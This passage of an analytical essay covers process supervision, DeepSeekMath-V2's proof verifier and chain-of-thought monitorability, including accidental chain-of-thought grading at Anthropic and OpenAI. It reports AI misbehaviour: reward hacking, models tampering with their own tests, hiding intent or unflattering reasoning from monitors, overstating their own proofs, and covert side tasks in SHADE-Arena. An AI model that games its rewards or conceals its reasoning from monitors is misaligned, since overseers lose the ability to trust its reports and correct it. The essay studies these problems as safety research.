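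Shao and colleagues therefore trained another model, the meta-verifier, to check the verifier's criticism. Experts scored some of the verifier's analyses on whether the problems they described were real and justified the verifier's score, and the meta-verifier learned to predict the experts' scores. The researchers multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so a correct verdict with an invented reason received little or no reward. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier scored proofs as accurately as before. The improvement may be somewhat exaggerated, because the meta-verifier both supplied the reward and measured the result.

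The next step was to train a model to write proofs, with the verifier's score as its reward. The group noticed that this model tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find a flaw. They changed the task so that the model had to write a proof and then grade it. The total reward was

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

The self-assessment score multiplies how close the model's own grade is to the verifier's by the quality of the model's written analysis. The table shows this calculation for some cases.

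| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's own score | Quality of the model's analysis | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.00 |

A model earns more reward for admitting a fatal error than for hiding it, and the most for finding and fixing the error before it answers. The researchers also included the grading rules in the model's instructions, along with the warning "if you cheat, we will know".

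As the model improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and experts needed more time to label new proofs. DeepSeek automated the labeling too. The verifier wrote several independent analyses of each proof, and the meta-verifier checked every analysis that reported a problem. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score as its label. If it confirmed none of the reported problems, the proof received a 1. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure completely replaced human labels. Shao and colleagues wrote that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgements, but gave no figure for the agreement.

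Mathematicians graded the final results. Using a great deal of computation, the model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. For each problem, it started with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each proof, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks. When it did not fully solve a problem, it usually identified the real flaws in its proof.

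Expert grading of the contest proofs is good evidence that the whole system worked. It can't show how much the verifier contributed, because the group did not train a comparable model with a different reward. Their other comparison, in which the model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 problems, is less convincing because their own verifier did the grading.

DeepSeekMath-V2 avoids some of the difficulties that DeepSeek had cited against PRMs and accepts the rest. Its verifier scores the whole proof, so nobody has to define a step. The verifier can write a long analysis, and the researchers can compare many analyses, which makes judging correctness easier than it is for a PRM that has to score each step immediately. The researchers retrained the verifier in every round to limit reward hacking. DeepSeek had cited such retraining as a drawback of PRMs, but it was worthwhile when there was no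 answer key to use instead.

This is technically outcome supervision, since each proof gets a single score rather than one per step. But the outcome is itself an argument, so a wrong step lowers the score even if the conclusion is true. Solution A from the earlier example, which reached 5 by dropping a minus sign, would no longer earn full marks. The verifier reads only the finished proof, not the chain of thought that led to it, so a model could write a sound proof after a search that no one had checked.

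### OpenAI's olympiad model

OpenAI had announced its result on the same olympiad a few months earlier. Its experimental model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42 points, just enough for a gold medal. Alex Wei, who led the work, belonged to MathGen, the team behind the 2023 study of process supervision.

In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Wei said that reinforcement learning had previously focused on verifiable rewards. The team got excited when a new technique brought progress on tasks whose results are hard to verify. The team worked in ordinary language instead of the proof checker Lean because it wanted methods that would apply outside mathematics. The system ran many lines of reasoning in parallel, but Brown said the team probably couldn't discuss the exact techniques.

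Wei's colleague Sheryl Hsu came closest to describing the reward. In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), she credited part of the success to "being able to grade outputs that aren't single answers". The grading could have used a proof verifier like DeepSeek's, a written rubric or a PRM. OpenAI probably graded more than final answers, but her remark doesn't show that it graded individual steps.

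The team's remarks also show how hard it had become for people to check the model's work. Wei called the style of its proofs "a little atrocious" and said the team had not put much effort into making them readable. Brown and Hsu, two of the three people on the core team, both said they were not able to grade the proofs. OpenAI hired former olympiad medallists to do it, and three of them agreed on the verdict for each proof. Two years earlier, in 2023, Lightman had predicted that step labels for olympiad problems would need annotators with more expertise.

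So few people can grade these proofs that supervising them with human labels would be hard at any scale. Yang and colleagues describe how developers extend training to such tasks with learned reward models, rubrics and language-model judges. They warn that the less these scores depend on independent evidence, the more open they are to miscalibration and exploitation. DeepSeek's last two rounds of training carried this risk because the verifier and meta-verifier were both language models. A proof with a type of error that both missed would have received a label of 1. The medallists at OpenAI and the mathematicians at DeepSeek provided independent evidence, but only on the final proofs.

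### What process supervision contributed

Process supervision could have contributed to these models through the people who worked on it, the data and scoring models it produced, or the method of rewarding each step in training. Commentators often treat evidence that those people contributed as evidence that developers used the method.

OpenAI published the names of the people who worked on its reasoning models, so there is strong evidence that some of them had earlier worked on process supervision. It is less clear how much that earlier work mattered. Cobbe and Kosaraju had been training verifiers for maths since 2021, before anyone at OpenAI published on process supervision, and might have worked on reasoning models anyway.

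Some evidence suggests that process supervision contributed to training data or scoring models. OpenAI ranked o1's answers with a learned scoring function, and it owned the largest set of human step labels in the field. It could have used those labels to train the function, to filter examples for o1 to imitate, or to test whether o1's reasoning was sound. Any of these uses would have been a real contribution without requiring step rewards during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI has not said that it did any of them. DeepSeek said that PRMs are good at ranking answers but did not report using one to train R1.

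There is only weak evidence that OpenAI used step rewards to train o1, and the developers of R1, Kimi k1.5 and QwQ-32B said they rewarded outcomes instead. R1 and Kimi k1.5 were released within five months of o1's announcement, and Kimi k1.5 matched o1's maths scores, so step rewards were not necessary for that level of performance. OpenAI may still have used them, and they may have reduced the data or computing it needed, but no public evidence supports the claim that o1 proves their value.

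DeepSeekMath-V2 is the hardest case to classify. Its researchers wanted to stop rewarding right answers reached by bad reasoning, which also concerned Uesato and colleagues when they measured trace error. One of them, Shao, had worked on step rewards before. Yet the paper cites neither Uesato and colleagues' DeepMind study nor the OpenAI one, and it gives more capable mathematical AI as its goal. The researchers may have needed to judge reasoning because they were working on proofs, and a proof with a false step is invalid.

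## Why some developers avoid grading the chain of thought

DeepSeek and Moonshot AI left reasoning steps unscored because scoring them seemed too resource-intensive or hindered learning. Other developers make the same choice for safety reasons. They want to read a model's chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour, and they expect it to be better evidence if training has never rewarded the model for how its reasoning looks. In 2023, OpenAI argued nearly the opposite, that rewarding approved steps would make reasoning more interpretable.

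### Reasoning as evidence

When training rewards only the final answer, a model that admits in its answer to having cheated is likely to lose reward, so it learns not to admit it. Training doesn't score the chain of thought and changes it mainly through its effect on the answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the chain of thought may still contain things that training has removed from the answer, including an intent to misbehave. A second AI system, the monitor, could read it and flag anything suspicious.

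Monitoring the chain of thought works only if the text contains the reasoning that matters. Models may write that reasoning down because they have to or because they tend to. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed number of layers. A result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes it as a token and reads it again, so any long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through the text. Models also tend to reason in writing even when they don't need to. Korbak and colleagues call this "propensity" and consider it less robust than necessity, because a model might have incentives to stop. Neither guarantees that people can understand the text, but models learn to write from human language and have mostly kept using words in the ordinary way. For example, some have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw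 in their reward.

Korbak and colleagues list process supervision among the things that could make a chain of thought a less faithful record of how the model reaches its decisions, citing both the DeepMind and OpenAI studies. Their examples are rewards for a chain of thought that is short, keeps to a certain style, avoids offensive content or uses valid steps. OpenAI found that penalising bad thoughts can teach a model to hide them without stopping the bad behaviour, a result the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *The Most Forbidden Technique*.

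The paper also describes risks that remain when training doesn't grade the reasoning. With enough outcome-based training, the text could drift away from readable language because nothing rewards readability. R1-Zero's mixture of English and Chinese was a mild case. Training on the final answer can also alter the reasoning, because the same network writes both. New architectures might not need to write their reasoning down at all.

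Korbak and colleagues think process supervision could make models reason in safer ways and help people supervise tasks whose results are hard to evaluate, as Ought had hoped. If it greatly improved alignment and reduced monitorability only slightly, a developer might decide the tradeoff was worthwhile. They warn that an unconditional promise to protect the chain of thought could rule out useful safety methods. They also consider it an open research question how much training pressure the text can take before it stops being informative.

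Some of the people behind this paper had worked on process supervision. Bowen Baker, one of its three senior authors, co-wrote OpenAI's 2023 study, and Geoffrey Irving, another of its 41 authors, worked on DeepMind's study. John Schulman and Ilya Sutskever, who also co-wrote the OpenAI study but had since moved to other companies, are two of the four experts who endorsed the paper. Uesato, Schulman and Jan Leike also co-wrote *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) cites it as evidence that models leave important, unflattering information out of their reasoning.

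The paper these researchers signed or endorsed leaves room for process supervision, so it doesn't clearly show that they changed their minds. The models had also changed since 2023, when the reasoning was a maths solution and the worst thing in it was usually a mistake. By 2025 the models were agents that could tamper with their own tests.

### Anthropic's repeated errors

When Anthropic published its risk update for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the company's policy was not to train against any system that monitors the chain of thought. Anthropic treats its monitors and audits like a test set, which researchers keep out of training so they can measure what a model has learned. A model trained on such a test might learn to pass it without behaving better elsewhere.

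The same document disclosed that Anthropic had accidentally broken this policy. A technical error exposed the chain of thought to the code that calculates rewards in about 8 percent of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes (individual attempts at a task). The affected episodes involved using a computer through its graphical interface, office work and a small set of scientific and technical problems. In some cases the reward came from preference models, which predict what people would like, so training could have favoured reasoning that looked good. The error also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

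At that point Anthropic did not know whether the error had changed how Mythos Preview reasoned. When its researchers replaced the model's reasoning on maths problems with a paraphrase, performance did not suffer, so the words probably had no private meaning. A less reassuring result came from SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. In attempts with a long chain of thought, the success rate had risen from about 0 percent to 3.8 percent. A more capable model might have managed that without the error, so this result can't establish whether the error contributed.

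Anthropic revised its estimates in a risk report that August. The report, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, put the share of exposed episodes at 5.1 percent for Mythos Preview, 0.2 percent for Opus 4.6, 1.4 percent for Opus 4.7, 0.27 percent for Opus 4.8, and 2.7 percent for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Mythos Preview figure is lower than April's, perhaps because it counts only episodes that Anthropic went on to train on. But more models were affected, and Anthropic admitted that it had found more leaks after thinking it had removed almost all of them. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic now believed that the exposure had substantially damaged Mythos Preview's monitorability, though it saw no sign that the reasoning had become less faithful. According to a news report carried by Webull, the 2.7 percent is a lower bound, and new controls are meant to bring exposure below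 0.1 percent.

After the April disclosure, the safety organisation Redwood Research published *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, which counted two earlier incidents. One was a separate error that exposed fewer than 0.01 percent of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training. The other involved Claude Opus 4, for which Anthropic seems not to have decided clearly whether to avoid such exposure.

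Redwood guessed that a few hours of work would have uncovered the larger error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and that a couple of person-weeks would have been enough for a fairly reliable check. The simplest check is to take 100 random episodes and read exactly what the reward code received. If 8 percent of episodes are exposed, the chance of drawing none of them is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. But 8 percent was Anthropic's figure only for Mythos Preview. At its later estimate of 0.2 percent for Opus 4.6, the same check would have found an exposed episode only about 18 percent of the time. Redwood also suggested changing the chain of thought, leaving the rest of the episode alone, and seeing whether the reward changes. This would work better for rare leaks because a computer can run it on any number of episodes.

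Redwood worried less about these models than about what the errors implied. If a company can't tell what it has trained on, its safety assessments of more dangerous models could be wrong without anyone knowing. Redwood also acknowledged that Anthropic's risk assessment relied little on reading the chain of thought, and did not consider the errors typical of the company's safety work. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the writers, thought Claude models revealed less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models, but suspected the main cause was that the effects of ordinary training on outputs had spread to the reasoning.

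### OpenAI's accidental grading

Redwood had praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training. OpenAI then found that it had accidentally graded the chain of thought in some past training runs. It had built a system to detect such grading automatically, and found runs in which language models that scored transcripts for the reward could read the chain of thought. OpenAI showed its findings to Redwood before publishing them, and Redwood assessed them in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

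For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5 percent of attempts, although Redwood could not tell whether that meant 1.5 percent of all the reinforcement learning or of one portion. OpenAI concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have had much effect. Graders gave similar scores with and without access to the reasoning, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant over the affected part of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on its monitorability score, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. In further experiments, researchers graded chains of thought on purpose. All but one of these experiments affected more samples than the accident had in any released model, and the properties the researchers examined did not change substantially.

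Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed, writing that this evidence removed about 80 percent of the extra concern raised by the accident. The remaining concern is about effects too rare for these tests to detect. For example, the affected grader scored 1.5 percent of attempts. If a model mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1 percent of those, and the grader marked them down, that would affect 15 in every million attempts (the review says 150, a multiplication error). This would not show up in the average scores, but a training run might be large enough for the model to learn not to mention the goal.

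The reviewer estimated about a 3 percent chance that the grading had suppressed something of this kind. Even if it had, the model's reasoning would probably still reveal any attempt to do something harmful. The greater loss would be early evidence that the model was misaligned, and later models trained on its output might inherit the misalignment.

How convincing this case is depends on how much the reader trusts OpenAI. The company did not publish the size of its reinforcement learning runs, which is commercially sensitive, so outsiders can't compare the accident with the experiments. Its staff told Redwood that the power-seeking example was unlikely but could not share their reasons. The reviewer found the case very reasonable if such gaps have innocent explanations, but not at all convincing to readers who suspect OpenAI of reporting selectively.

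### Policy in September 2026

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced tests for tracking monitorability. In one type, researchers slip a hint into a problem and ask a monitor whether the hint influenced the model's answer. In others, the monitor must identify which steps the model took or whether it cheated. OpenAI later released data and code so that other developers could run the tests. It also updated its existing system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, to include results for models going back to o1. Korbak and colleagues had recommended this kind of reporting.

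OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a substantial fall in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models. Most of the fall came from shorter chains of thought that left out evidence the monitor needed. Astra could also do far more than its predecessors without any written reasoning, which weakens the argument that models need to write out their reasoning for hard tasks. OpenAI was still looking for the cause but was "fairly confident" that it was not significant direct grading of the reasoning. If OpenAI is right, a chain of thought can lose much of its value as evidence even when developers do not grade it.

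OpenAI released Astra anyway because other tests suggested that it was better aligned. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is encouraging, but the drop is harder to interpret because the monitor may be missing more misbehaviour.

In the card, OpenAI calls preserving chain-of-thought monitorability a core goal of its research. Its firmest promise is not to accept a further loss of monitoring beyond some unstated limit unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour extends to new situations. This promise covers monitoring in general and does not mention grading. OpenAI adds that the monitoring could use evidence other than the chain of thought, such as the network's internal activations. It is also studying ways to train models to be more monitorable without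 teaching them to hide things, so feedback on reasoning could return in another form.

Anthropic's rule was more explicit, but it had exceptions even apart from the accidents. Mythos Preview learned to imitate some examples that had passed through a filter that could read their reasoning. Early in training, it also imitated transcripts from older Claude models. Those models had learned from still older ones, the earliest of which had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described Mythos 5.1 as among the best models Anthropic had tested at controlling the contents of its own reasoning. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

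### Sound steps and faithful records

OpenAI's 2023 position and the later warning conflict less than they seem to because they concern different kinds of feedback. OpenAI's annotators would have rejected an invalid step such as "3 × 14 = 52", and training on their verdicts would have pushed the model to write 42 instead. If the rest of the solution uses that number, the model's reasoning has improved as well as its text. A penalty for intent might apply to a line such as "I'll change the test so that my code passes". The model can avoid that penalty by omitting the line and still change the test.

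Scoring validity carries some risk too, and Korbak and colleagues include it in their list. If a model has memorised an answer, as Mang and colleagues suspected theirs had, a faithful record would be "I remember that the answer is 12". A scorer looking for valid steps would give a higher score to a correct derivation of 12, even if the model composed it to justify an answer it already had. Such a derivation would be worse evidence of how the model reached its answer.

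The risk of grading the chain of thought should be smallest on problems that a model can't solve without writing its reasoning down. The text is then part of the computation, so correcting a step changes what the model does next. On easier problems the model may write its reasoning only out of habit, and training can change the text without changing the computation. Redwood expected training on the chain of thought to affect mostly what a model tends to write, rather than what it needs to write. Step scores might therefore be safest on hard mathematics, though models that can do more without writing, such as Astra, would need written reasoning for fewer problems.

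Whether to grade each step also depends on who the text is for. The solutions in OpenAI's 2023 study were the model's whole response, and readers have good reason to want each line of a response to be correct and clear. Reasoning models since o1 produce private reasoning before answering the user. A developer could grade every step of the answer and leave the reasoning ungraded, which is close to what DeepSeek did when its verifier scored finished proofs. This gives up some of the intended benefits of process supervision, and it doesn't fully protect the reasoning from the influence of grading, because training on answers can spill over into it. Redwood thought this spillover could easily matter more than the small amount of accidental grading at OpenAI, and warned activists and company staff against focusing too much on the accidents.

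Karnofsky's version of process supervision largely avoids the problem because the overseer approves the model's actions without scoring the reasoning behind them. A developer could adopt it and still use the chain of thought as evidence, although the same spillover could still affect it.

The remaining conflict is between two uses of the reasoning text. In 2023, OpenAI wanted to train models to write reasoning that people endorse. But anyone who reads the text to find out what a model intends needs it to include reasoning that people would not endorse. Scoring reasoning steps in maths but not in tasks where a model might do harm may not be enough to keep these uses separate. Anthropic warns that supervising the chain of thought in training could affect its safety tests even when the training tasks are quite different from the tests.

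A fairly simple experiment would help to measure how step scores affect monitorability. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same maths problems, one with answer checks alone and the other with step scores as well, and compare their monitorability on tasks outside maths. OpenAI made a roughly similar comparison with its second training run of GPT-5.4 Instant, but it tested accidental exposure to graders, not deliberate scoring of steps.
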